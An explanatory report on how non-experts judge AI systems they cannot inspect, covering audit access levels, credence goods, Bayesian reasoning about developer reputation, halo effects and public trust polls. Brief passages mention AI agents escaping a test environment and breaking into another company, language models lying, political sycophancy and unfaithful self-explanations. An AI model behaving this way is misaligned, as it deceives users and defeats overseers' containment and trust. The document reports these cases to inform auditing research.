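# How non-experts judge AI systems they cannot inspect, and whether the developer's reputation biases them

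## Who judges AI systems from the outside, and what they can see

Most people who judge an AI system did not help build it and cannot inspect it. A parent deciding whether a chatbot is safe for a child, or a hospital manager choosing between two products, relies on the system's answers, the name of the company that made it and what that company says about it. People make purchases and open investigations based on these judgements, but it is unclear how much the judgements depend on the system's answers and how much on the company's name.

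A non-expert evaluator is someone who judges an AI system without specialist training in how developers build or test such systems. This includes experts in other fields, such as a cardiologist who rates a medical chatbot. The verdict is the evaluator's overall judgement, such as whether the system is safe, biased or better than a rival. Limited access means that the evaluator can query the system or see its outputs, but cannot see its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its training data or the developer's internal test results.

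### The people

Paid raters do much of the routine judging. Researchers and companies recruit them, often through crowdworking sites, show them a question with one or two answers, and collect a score or a preference. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a template for documenting such evaluations, covers whether raters are among the system's intended users and whether they know the subject. Doctors and teachers can judge more reliably in their own fields than laypeople, but they cost more and may not see a system as its users do. In one study that *SPHERE* uses as an example, twelve professional journalists spent up to an hour with a tool that suggests story angles, then rated how helpful and how mentally demanding they found it. Their ratings are evidence of the tool's usefulness but give little basis for judging its safety.

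Ordinary users see only their own conversations. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) still counts them among the auditors of AI, because everyday use reveals failures that controlled testing may miss. Users can report an incident, but they cannot tell whether the fault occurs once in ten conversations or once in a million, so even a real incident is not enough evidence for a broader verdict such as "this chatbot is dangerous".

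Journalists can collect many cases and compare them. A well-known example is their scrutiny of COMPAS, a tool American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, argued that the tool's false positives (people it marked as likely to reoffend who then did not) were disproportionately Black. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated across groups, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same data when they use different definitions of fairness. More access to the tool would not have settled that dispute. A newspaper reader who cannot follow the statistics has to choose between two sources, and reputation is the obvious basis for choosing.

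Buyers can see more than ordinary users, at least once they have bought. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a scheme for investigating AI incidents, a company that deploys another firm's model typically has the usage logs, the standing instructions given to the model, the document stores it draws on and a trace of the actions it took, but not the weights or the training data. Most of what the company has exists only once the model is running in its business. Without a trial run, a buyer comparing systems and prices sees about what any user sees, plus the sales documents.

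The two schemes classify regulators differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* treats a regulator who arrives after an incident as the standard example of someone who can see only a system's inputs and outputs, whereas Vadlamani and colleagues list regulators as having partial or full access to its internals. Both can be right, because an inspector with legal powers can demand records, while an official who first learns of a system through an accident depends on the company's cooperation. In either case, the official judges compliance with rules, which in some places include laws that require outside audits.

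Accountants, product testers and other professional auditors work mainly from records, interviews and checks on a company's internal controls, and they deliver a formal opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds both models and warnings for AI in these professions. Financial auditing has long had an "expectations gap": the public believes that a clean audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise much less. People could easily misread an AI company's clean report in the same way, especially if they see only the headline result. The paper also cites the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when an auditor earns most of its revenue from a few large clients.

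### Four levels of access

An evaluator may have roughly four levels of access to an AI system: reading sample outputs, querying the system, seeing documents about it, and inspecting its weights and training data. The usual technical terms divide access a little differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls querying "black-box" access, a partial view of the system's inner workings "grey-box", and a full view, with the ability to retrain the model, "white-box". It treats access to documents, source code, training data and internal test results as a separate kind, called "outside-the-box". The four levels therefore do not strictly build on one another, since someone may have many documents but no way to query the system. They are still useful for sorting faults by the access needed to find them.

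People who know a subject can catch plain errors just by reading sample outputs. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine, a pharmacist who reads the answer will notice, even without knowing anything about AI. Studying the developer's publicity would not have revealed the error.

Querying can bring out a fault that lies in the pattern of answers. Take a system that sorts loan applicants and treats two groups differently on average. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measure this as the demographic parity gap:

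gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

Detecting a difference between two groups' averages takes many queries spread over both groups, so one answer, or a handful that someone else picked, cannot reveal it. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with a range of gaps and had an automated auditor estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. When the auditing program was reasonably large, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An outsider who can send many queries through the public interface therefore loses little by not seeing the internals when measuring this kind of gap.

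Some faults are in how a company operates rather than in its model, and auditors need documents to find them. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, gives an example in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). An auditor cannot learn whether a developer's monitoring covers all the places where it runs its models by querying the finished product. Documents can also guide tests of the model. If they show that an unrepresentative group of people wrote the training examples, an auditor knows which social biases to test for.

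A company's documents can also miss faults because nobody there noticed them or because somebody is hiding them. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse content, that others had overlooked. The clearest evidence on concealment comes from an experiment by Goyal and colleagues in which a dishonest developer, asked about one input, returns the model's answer to a different one. They chose the substitute so that it flipped the yes-or-no prediction and still looked plausible. They then measured how often a detector ranked a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only the predictions, the detector stayed at about 0.50 however many queries it had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and access to two of its inner layers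 added 0.06 and 0.05. These were toy classifiers with five input features, so the numbers will not carry over to a commercial chatbot. The reason for the failure is more general, because nobody can tell from a plausible yes or no which question produced it.

### How far querying gets an outsider

At the start of 2024, outside audits of the leading proprietary systems had mostly consisted of querying them, which Casper and colleagues argued was not enough. Queries can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can prove that none exists. The results depend on which inputs the tester thought of, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. A tester who can only query a system also cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one behind a good filter. Asking the system to explain its decisions does not help much, because language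 models' explanations tend not to match how they reached those decisions.

One of their examples is political sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to the user's political views. A tester with query access can pose as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the replies, but those comparisons give no assurance about how the model will reply next time. A tester with access to the internals can check whether the model's internal state represents the user's political leaning. If no classifier can detect that leaning from the internals, there is much better reason to think the model will not pander to it.

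*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the main counterargument from the same year, argues that an informative audit requires at least query access, because repeated querying is easy, works on any kind of model and faithfully shows how the system would behave in practice. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, since query access can be necessary but insufficient. The claim of faithfulness, however, holds only if the developer gives the auditor the same system and the same answers as everyone else, and it fails in the swapped-answer experiment.

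Later results make it hard to say in general how much access is enough. Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors to spot lies told by four openly available language models. Access to one inner layer improved detection by 0.13 on average on the same scale, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With full access and the most data, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but averaged 0.67 on other kinds. An auditor with deep access can evidently still be wrong, and may be more confident in the wrong judgment.

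*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to work. Time can be short. For example, two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Evaluators who get no access before release have to test the public product, where safety filters can hide what the model can do and usage limits may keep the sample too small for firm statistics. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of the leading systems had only the same access as ordinary users as of December 2025.

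In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

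In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a more generous arrangement, under which staff from four specialist organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering them saved versions of models, source code, training data, technical documentation and talks with its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month placement for a team of six, who may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work.

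Critics think this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objects to the narrow scope, the rules about which employees assessors may freely talk to, and the lack of access to internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for such work exist yet. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what assessors may publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it redacts confidential material but does not seek approval of the full text.

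Everyone in this arrangement is a specialist. A non-expert evaluator gets only a report from it, possibly with passages missing, and then has to decide whether to trust the assessor as well as the developer.

### Names, labels and a split score

Developer reputation is what people believe about a system's developer before they examine the system. It often attaches to a model family, which is a series of models from one developer under one name, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. A developer stereotype is a general belief about a developer, its country or its model family that someone applies to every system the developer makes. For example, "That company's models are the careful ones" is a stereotype if the speaker extends it to a model that was just released. A halo effect occurs when a good or bad overall impression spreads to qualities for which there is no separate evidence, as when a reader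 assumes that a well-written answer is accurate.

Researchers measure how a name affects judgements by looking for a label effect, which is the change in a judgement when the same output is attributed to a different source. In a blind evaluation, the evaluator does not know which system or developer produced the output. Both terms also apply when the evaluator is a language-model reviewer, a language model that grades other systems' outputs.

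The most informative design varies the true source and the stated source independently. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues that did this. Participants played repeated rounds of a game in which each side can cooperate or betray the other. They faced either a human or a bot, and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost that advantage when people were truthfully told they were facing a bot. If the researchers had always told the truth, they could not have separated the bots' skill from people's reaction to the word "bot".

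The same design works for two developers. Evaluators rate one output from developer A and one from developer B on a ten-point scale, and the experimenter shows each output sometimes under A's name and sometimes under B's. The scores below are invented.

| | Under A's name | Under B's name |
|---|---|---|
| A's output | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| B's output | 6.8 | 6.2 |

With the correct labels, A scores 7.4 and B scores 6.2, a gap of 1.2 points. Putting B's name on A's output lowers the score from 7.4 to 6.8. Then replacing A's output with B's lowers it from 6.8 to 6.2. The name and the output therefore each account for 0.6 points, or half of the gap. Changing the output first and the name second gives the same split.

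With real scores, the split usually depends on whether the name or the output is changed first. Suppose A's output had scored 7.2 under B's name, with the other three scores as before. If the name were changed first, 0.2 of the gap would be attributed to the name and 1.0 to the output. If the output were changed first, 0.6 would be attributed to each. The name would matter more for the weaker output, and a single figure for "the effect of the name" would be an average (0.4 here) of two different effects.

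A blind evaluation takes fewer resources to compare the outputs, provided that the evaluators cannot guess the source from the style. Measuring how much the names affect the scores also requires collecting scores with the names shown. Outside an experiment, outputs nearly always carry their own maker's name, so the buyer in this example would see the 7.4 and the 6.2 but could not tell from those two numbers how much of the difference came from the name.

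## When a developer's reputation is evidence and when it is a bias

A buyer who judges an AI system partly by its developer's name may be making a mistake or making sensible use of limited information, depending on how accurate the developer's reputation is and what else the buyer could find out about the system.

### Goods whose quality buyers cannot check

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can learn their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives petrol as an example of an ordinary good, whose characteristics everyone knows. Clothes are a search good, which buyers inspect before they pay, and wine is an experience good, whose quality they learn by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers often cannot judge even after using them. Car repair is a common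 example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether the old part needed replacing. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that the owner therefore still worries about having paid for nothing after the repair is done and the bill is settled.

A buyer can compare the prices of AI systems in advance and learn within a few weeks of use whether a system drafts decent letters. But someone with limited access may never learn whether it treats two groups of users alike or keeps their conversations private, so for that person these are credence qualities. Just as a mechanic usually diagnoses a car as well as repairing it, an AI developer often decides which safety tests its system needs, runs them and announces the results.

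Buyers have the most reason to rely on reputation when they cannot check quality, which is also when reputation is least likely to be accurate. A restaurant that serves bad food loses customers, but a developer whose system is slightly biased against some loan applicants may lose none, because nobody notices the bias. Millions of satisfied users are good evidence that a chatbot is pleasant and useful, but weak evidence about faults those users could not see. A reputation for safety or privacy deserves more weight if it comes from inspections, court cases or incident investigations.

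### How a novice can choose between experts

A developer knows more about its own system than almost anyone else, so deciding whether to believe its claims is a version of an older problem in philosophy. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe when the novice has no opinions on the subject worth relying on. With AI, a developer might say its chatbot is safe for children while an outside researcher says it is not.

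Goldman considers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including their credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The arguments are of limited help because many of their premises are what he calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which is some indication of greater expertise. A quick and polished delivery is a much poorer guide because people can acquire it through coaching, which a large developer can afford more easily than a lone critic can.

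A novice can often find out whether an expert has a stake in the conclusion. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of company-sponsored ones. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies could be choosing to fund studies of their more promising drugs. But if company-sponsored studies almost never reach unfavourable conclusions, another favourable one gives a reader little new information. The same reasoning applies to a developer's report on its own model.

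Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has. Novices can sometimes check it even in a field where they cannot usually judge the answers, he argues, because a question can be too hard for them at one time and easy at another. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something the rest of us do not, and we can establish this without learning any astronomy. Similarly, if a car starts after a repair, its owner has evidence that the mechanic's diagnosis was right.

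Non-experts eventually find out whether some claims about AI systems were true. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026, people with no technical training learned that the environment had not contained them. But if a developer says that its model has no hidden bias, and nobody with the right access ever checks, the claim never becomes a success or failure in the developer's track record.

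Track records can also support conclusions about newcomers. Goldman argues that when proven experts train others, their students plausibly have comparable knowledge, though some teachers pass on their expertise better than others. By analogy, a good record for earlier models in a family is some evidence about a new one, provided largely the same people built and tested it using largely the same methods.

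Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed", since novices can only sometimes find the track records they need. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices can reliably get from doubt to a better-justified judgement when experts conflict. But a buyer or a parent often has to decide anyway, so it still matters how much weight a record should have.

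### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives an exact answer if the inputs are known. Its simplest form uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence gives no reason to believe or doubt the claim.

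In this example, which uses invented numbers, a system is "sound" if it would pass a close inspection by specialists. Among past systems that were inspected, 90% of firm A's passed, compared with 60% of firm B's. Each firm now releases a new system, and a non-expert asks each system twenty questions. A sound system gives no bad answers in 80% of such tests, and an unsound one in 50%, so a test with no bad answers has a likelihood ratio of 80/50, or 1.6, in favor of the system being sound.

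Firm A's starting odds are 90/10, or 9. A clean test raises them to 9 × 1.6 = 14.4, a probability of 14.4/15.4, or 93.5%. Firm B's odds start at 60/40, or 1.5, and rise to 2.4, a probability of 70.6%. The two systems did equally well on the test, but the evaluator should still be much more confident in firm A's.

Now suppose the evaluator has a far better test, which 95% of sound systems pass but only 1.9% of unsound ones do. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 50, and the probabilities become 99.8% and 98.7%. The following table adds the results for systems that fail.

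| | Firm A's system | Firm B's system |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 90% | 60% |
| Passes the lay test | 93.5% | 70.6% |
| Fails the lay test | 78.3% | 37.5% |
| Passes the better test | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Fails the better test | 31.4% | 7.1% |

With only the lay test, the evaluator should prefer firm A's system whatever the test shows, because even if it fails and firm B's passes, firm A's is still ahead, 78.3% to 70.6%. With the better test, the same pair of results should lead the evaluator to prefer firm B's system, 98.7% to 31.4%. So people with weak access who rely heavily on developers' names may be reasoning well, and giving them better access may change their verdicts more than telling them to ignore the brand.

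Repeating the lay test helps if the repetitions are independent. Four clean results in a row would bring firm B's system to 90.8%, slightly above where firm A's started. But if the same person asked another sixty questions of the same kind, they would probably miss the same faults each time, so the later rounds would add much less than independent tests would.

### Four ways to misuse a reputation

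The calculation assumes that the track record is correct and current. If firm A has since cut its testing staff and only 60% of its new systems are sound, a system that passes the lay test has a 70.6% chance of being sound, but an evaluator who relies on the old record will put it at 93.5%. The test is unlikely to correct this mistake, because half of all unsound systems pass it. An accurate record can also cover the wrong kind of system, for instance if inspectors examined only chatbots and the new product takes actions on the user's computer. Many records are also short. If "90%" means nine systems out of ten, a common rule for small samples adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure, which puts the chance that the next system is sound at 10/12, or about 83%.

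Counting the reputation twice is a different error, and it can happen even when the record is perfect. Suppose the evaluator knows firm A's record and then reads a magazine article that calls it the most trustworthy developer. If the article relies on the same record, it adds no new information. An evaluator who still multiplies by 9 again gets odds of 9 × 9 × 1.6 = 129.6, or 99.2%, and the doubt shrinks from 6.5% to 0.8%. The same mistake raises firm B from 70.6% to 78.3%. Firm B benefits too because its record is better than even, but a firm whose systems mostly failed would look worse than it should.

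Goldman proves the general point. Let H be the claim that the system is sound, X a source that endorses H, and Y a second source that endorses it too. The likelihood ratio for both endorsements together is

[P(X endorses | H) × P(Y endorses | X endorses and H)] / [P(X endorses | not H) × P(Y endorses | X endorses and not H)]

If Y is just as likely to follow X when H is false as when it is true, the second terms on the top and bottom of the ratio are equal. They cancel, leaving the same ratio as X alone would give. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". The result is the same whether Y follows X in 80% of cases or in 40%. Y adds evidence only if it had some chance of noticing an error that X missed, for example by running its own tests or checking X's reasoning. Ten news stories that repeat a developer's safety announcement should therefore count about as much as the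 announcement alone, unless some of the reporters checked it.

The name can also change how an evaluator reads the answers. Suppose both systems decline to give advice about a drug dose. The evaluator, who admires firm A, sees its refusal as careful and treats it as three times as likely from a sound system as from an unsound one. The evaluator sees the identical refusal from firm B as evasive and gives it no weight. The evaluator's probability that the system is sound is then 96.4% for firm A and 60% for firm B, a wider gap than the firms' records justify. Treating the refusals differently would be legitimate if the evaluator had specific evidence that firm A's systems refuse only when a question is dangerous and that firm B's refuse at random. General admiration for firm A is not such evidence, and the evaluator has already included it in the starting odds.

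The remaining error is to assume that a developer known for its skill is also safe or honest. If the inspections covered only accuracy, firm A's 90% is weak evidence of whether the firm tells the truth about what it does with users' data. Skill is some evidence of safety, because a developer needs it to find and repair faults. It is weaker evidence of honesty, because a skilled company may be just as tempted as a less skilled one to hide a problem, and better at hiding it.

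### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920. *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) distinguishes two versions of it. In the weaker version, people assume that someone they like has other good qualities they haven't observed, or they interpret an ambiguous trait more kindly. In the stronger version, their overall impression of the person changes how they judge things they can see or hear for themselves.

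They looked for the stronger version by showing 118 University of Michigan students one of two seven-minute interviews with the same psychology instructor, a Belgian with a noticeable accent. In one he was friendly and respectful towards students. In the other he was cold, and said he set weekly quizzes because otherwise "you can't trust them to do the reading". On an eight-point scale, the students' average liking for him was 5.48 after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one. Most students who saw the warm interview found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold one found it irritating. Ratings of his mannerisms differed in the same way. About half of the warm group liked his accent, while the great majority of the cold group found it irritating.

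The instructor might have smiled more in the warm interview, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the recordings without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost equally in both. The silent recordings could not test his accent, which he may have softened when playing the friendly role, so the accent result is less secure than those for looks and mannerisms.

The students did not realise that their feelings about the instructor had affected their ratings of his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most of those asked denied this, and students who had seen the cold interview tended to believe the reverse, that these features had made them like him less. Asking evaluators whether a developer's name influenced them is therefore a poor way to find out, because they can sincerely deny a bias they have. For the same reason, Nisbett and Wilson think institutions need rules on blind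 review and conflicts of interest even for honest people.

Two other findings are closer to the AI case than the one about an instructor's manner. In an earlier experiment by Landy and Sigall, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, male students gave an essay higher marks when they believed an attractive woman had written it than when they believed an unattractive one had, and the difference was especially large for a poor essay. *Tasteful Brands* reports that products taste better to people when they see the brand as warm and competent. Neither finding shows how large the effect would be for a chatbot's answers, which readers can sometimes check against other sources.

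### Warmth and competence

Research on stereotypes complicates the halo effect, which suggests that someone who thinks well of a developer will think well of everything about it. According to the stereotype content model, people judge others mainly on warmth (whether they have good intentions) and competence (whether they can carry those intentions out). *Brands as intentional agents framework* (Kervyn, Fiske and Malone, 2012) reviews surveys in which people often rated a group high on one and low on the other. American respondents tended to pity elderly people, whom they saw as warm but incompetent, and to envy rich people, whom they saw as competent but cold.

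People stereotype countries in similar ways. Europeans rated Germany as competent but cold and Portugal as warm but incompetent. People rated a country as less warm if they thought it was in conflict with their own, and as more competent if they thought it was powerful. If these patterns extend to AI, people might assume that a developer from a powerful rival country is skilled but distrust its motives, even before anyone has tried its product. This is an extrapolation that the surveys did not test.

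Kervyn and colleagues argue that people perceive companies in much the same way. In their two studies, consumers judged brands on both intentions and ability, and these judgements were associated with different emotions and behaviour towards the brands. A decade later, Kervyn de Meerendré, Fiske and Malone reported that research on brands had replicated the finding that perceived intentions matter more than perceived ability, and that others had applied the framework to products' countries of origin.

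This makes the direction of the fourth error harder to predict. One evaluator may reason that a company clever enough to build a leading model must also be responsible, while another may assume that such a powerful company must be ruthless. Both use evidence about ability to judge intentions. Research on trust in AI often separates the two. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, for example, distinguishes whether a system meets its users' needs from whether it shows good intentions towards them.

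People also judge the systems themselves on warmth and competence. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, ran nine studies with 3,300 participants in total. In one, 154 people rated existing systems, including virtual assistants, recommendation systems and game-playing programs, on five-point scales, and generally saw them as more competent than warm. Game-playing programs averaged 3.65 for competence and 2.66 for warmth. The gap was smaller for virtual assistants, which averaged 3.68 and 3.11.

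In the largest study, 1,040 people played two rounds of a game for small sums of money with an AI partner. Each player had ten tokens and could pass some to the other, and every token passed was multiplied by five. McKee and colleagues had trained the partners to give more or less weight to the human player's score. Participants read a description of this weighting and then rated the partner. Partners whose rewards were most closely aligned with the player's averaged 3.08 for warmth, compared with 2.26 for the least aligned. It was reasonable to infer warmth from the description, because the partners' incentives did differ.

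The competence ratings are harder to defend. Some participants had to press a button before their partner would choose, while others saw it begin on its own. The second group rated their partner as more competent (3.68 against 3.36). Acting without a prompt may suggest ability, but it is weak evidence of playing well. Many current AI systems carry out long tasks unprompted, and evaluators may be crediting them with skill on similarly weak evidence.

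In the first round, participants passed more tokens to partners they saw as warmer, but perceived competence was not measurably related to how many they passed. In the second round, both were related to how much people gave, warmth more strongly. Yet when people in other studies wrote freely about AI systems, they used slightly more words about competence than about warmth (10.7% of the text compared with 9.4% in one study). The traits people mention most when they describe a system may therefore not be the ones that make them willing to cooperate with it.

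None of the nine studies varied the developer. McKee and colleagues suggest that a system's status might partly reflect who made it, and that people might see a system as warmer if they share a nationality or values with its developers, but they leave both ideas to future research. In their survey, perceived competence was associated with perceived status, but more strongly with perceived autonomy.

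### When a label effect shows bias

People can rate the same answer higher under firm A's name than under firm B's without being biased. In the worked example, two careful evaluators who see the same clean lay test, one under each name, should report 93.5% and 70.6%, a difference of almost 23 percentage points with no error in reasoning. If an experimenter had swapped the labels, the evaluators would have reached false conclusions from false information, but they would still have reasoned correctly from what they knew.

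The same objection applies to ratings of a single answer. A reader who cannot verify a medical claim has some reason to trust it more if it comes from a system with a good record on medical questions. Experiments like the one with bots and humans that Yasseri and colleagues describe can measure how much the stated source affects ratings, but they cannot by themselves determine how much it should. It could even be a mistake for the label to have no effect, because someone who judges both firms' systems the same after a weak test is ignoring useful information.

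Comparing people's beliefs with inspection results can show whether a developer's reputation is accurate. If evaluators think that 90% of firm A's systems are sound and close inspection finds that only 60% are, their belief about the firm is wrong, even if they use it sensibly. This comparison requires inspection results for many systems from each developer, and such results are scarce for credence qualities, which users cannot verify even after using a system.

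Researchers can also ask people for a probability before and after they see the evidence. Suppose evaluators start at 90% for firm A and 60% for firm B, which are odds of 9 and 1.5, and then see identical answers from both. The answers should normally multiply both odds by the same amount, so firm A's odds should still be six times firm B's. If the evaluators finish at 95% and 60%, the odds are 19 and 1.5, and firm A's are almost thirteen times firm B's. Unless they have specific reasons to think that the answers mean different things from different developers, they have either counted firm A's reputation again or read the same answers more favourably under its name. Researchers would need many participants, because small errors in reported percentages change the odds a great deal near 100%.

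Judgements of fully visible qualities are more direct evidence of bias. A developer's record is no reason to think that an answer on the screen has fewer spelling mistakes than it does, or that it stays within a word limit it exceeds. If the developer's name shifts these judgements when readers have the time and ability to check, the result resembles the stronger halo effect that Nisbett and Wilson looked for.

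An experimenter can tell participants that a coin toss decided which developer's name would appear on each answer. The name then carries no information about the source, so if participants still judge answers differently depending on the name, the difference is hard to justify. This works only if participants believe the experimenter and cannot recognise the real developer from the style of the answer.

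## Surveys of what the public thinks of AI developers

A developer's name can change how someone judges an AI system only if that person already believes something about the developer. Opinion polls show how many people hold such beliefs and how favourable those beliefs are. Because respondents do not judge an AI system's answers, the polls cannot measure how the developer's name affects those judgments.

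### Trust before ChatGPT

Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. They asked each person how much confidence they had in five of fifteen organisations "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". The share with at least a fair amount of confidence was 50% for university researchers, 49% for the US military and 44% for "tech companies". Facebook came last, and more than four in ten people had no confidence in it.

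The survey came soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, but Facebook had already scored well below other organisations in a pilot survey in July 2017. Other polls had found that people distrusted the company particularly over personal data, and they seem to have extended this distrust to AI. That is reasonable when they are judging whether Facebook will act in the public interest, though less reasonable when they are judging whether its AI is accurate.

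When Zhang and Dafoe asked about managing AI rather than developing it, 41% of respondents had confidence in "tech companies", but people had less confidence in each big company the survey named. A poll about "AI companies" may therefore be a poor guide to what people think of any particular one.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 524 machine-learning researchers a similar question in autumn 2019 and compared their answers with the 2018 survey. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). A dash marks companies that the public survey left out.

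| | Researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.40 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | – |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Apple | 1.05 | 1.29 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.33 |
| Tencent | 0.69 | – |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Alibaba | 0.57 | – |
| Baidu | 0.50 | – |

The public and the researchers gave Microsoft and Google almost the same scores, and both groups put Facebook last among the American companies. The public trusted Amazon about as much as Google, but the researchers trusted it much less. The public's scores for Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Apple were within 0.11 points of each other, while the researchers' scores spanned 0.55 points. The public seems to have seen little difference among the big companies other than Facebook.

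OpenAI's score of 1.44 is a poor measure of its reputation. The question was about a non-profit AI research organisation, with OpenAI as the example, and respondents could open a note explaining that OpenAI "seeks to develop safe AI". Zhang and Dafoe added such notes for organisations that the public did not know well, so many respondents were probably rating the description.

Researchers and the public disagreed most about institutions that are not companies. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the public gave it 1.56. Researchers gave the United Nations 1.74, while the public gave it 1.06.

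Small differences in these scores mean little. The researchers answered a differently worded question a year later, only 17% of those invited took part, and the paper's tables give inconsistent values for the public's score for Facebook, from 0.78 to 0.91. The gap over Amazon is large enough to remain meaningful despite these problems.

The researchers' scores are not a standard of accuracy either. They understood the technology better than the public did, but did not necessarily know how each company behaved. Despite their technical training, their trust in the same companies also varied with where they had studied. Researchers with a first degree from an American university trusted Western companies 0.71 points more than Chinese ones, while the gap was 0.27 for those with a first degree from China. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, averaged 1.59 among the China-educated and 0.54 among the US-educated,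 though only 17 and 23 people, respectively, rated it. These differences may partly reflect disagreement about which public a company ought to serve.

### Which names people recognise

*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey that asked 2,187 registered voters which companies they had heard of. At least 92% had heard of each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta (Facebook's parent company). The figure was 74% for OpenAI, 47% for Anthropic, 42% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek and 15% for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Only 1.8% claimed to know an invented firm called Moros, which indicates that few respondents were ticking names at random.

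Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults about products instead, listing each with its maker in brackets. Of these adults, 90% were familiar with ChatGPT, 83% with Google's Gemini, and 51% each with Claude and Grok. Grok, xAI's chatbot, was much better known than "xAI" had been among voters three months earlier, possibly because the list also gave Musk's name. An experiment that labels an answer "xAI" may therefore find no effect only because most people do not know the company, and the label "Grok, from Elon Musk" might have a large effect.

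Recognition of AI developers also varies between groups. Alvarez and colleagues found that Democrats were 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, and voters aged 18 to 30 were 29 points more likely than those over 65 to have heard of DeepSeek. A label effect averaged over a sample could therefore reflect a sizeable effect in one group and almost none in another.

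### Opinions in 2026

Many people who recognise these companies have no settled view of which one to trust with AI. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release from a consultancy, reports a May poll of 1,566 registered voters on which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Google came first with 10%, while 59% chose none of the eight or were unsure. Because the 59% combines those two answers, it doesn't show how many voters distrust all eight companies and how many are unsure. The same voters readily named a leader in older fields, with 54% choosing Google for online search.

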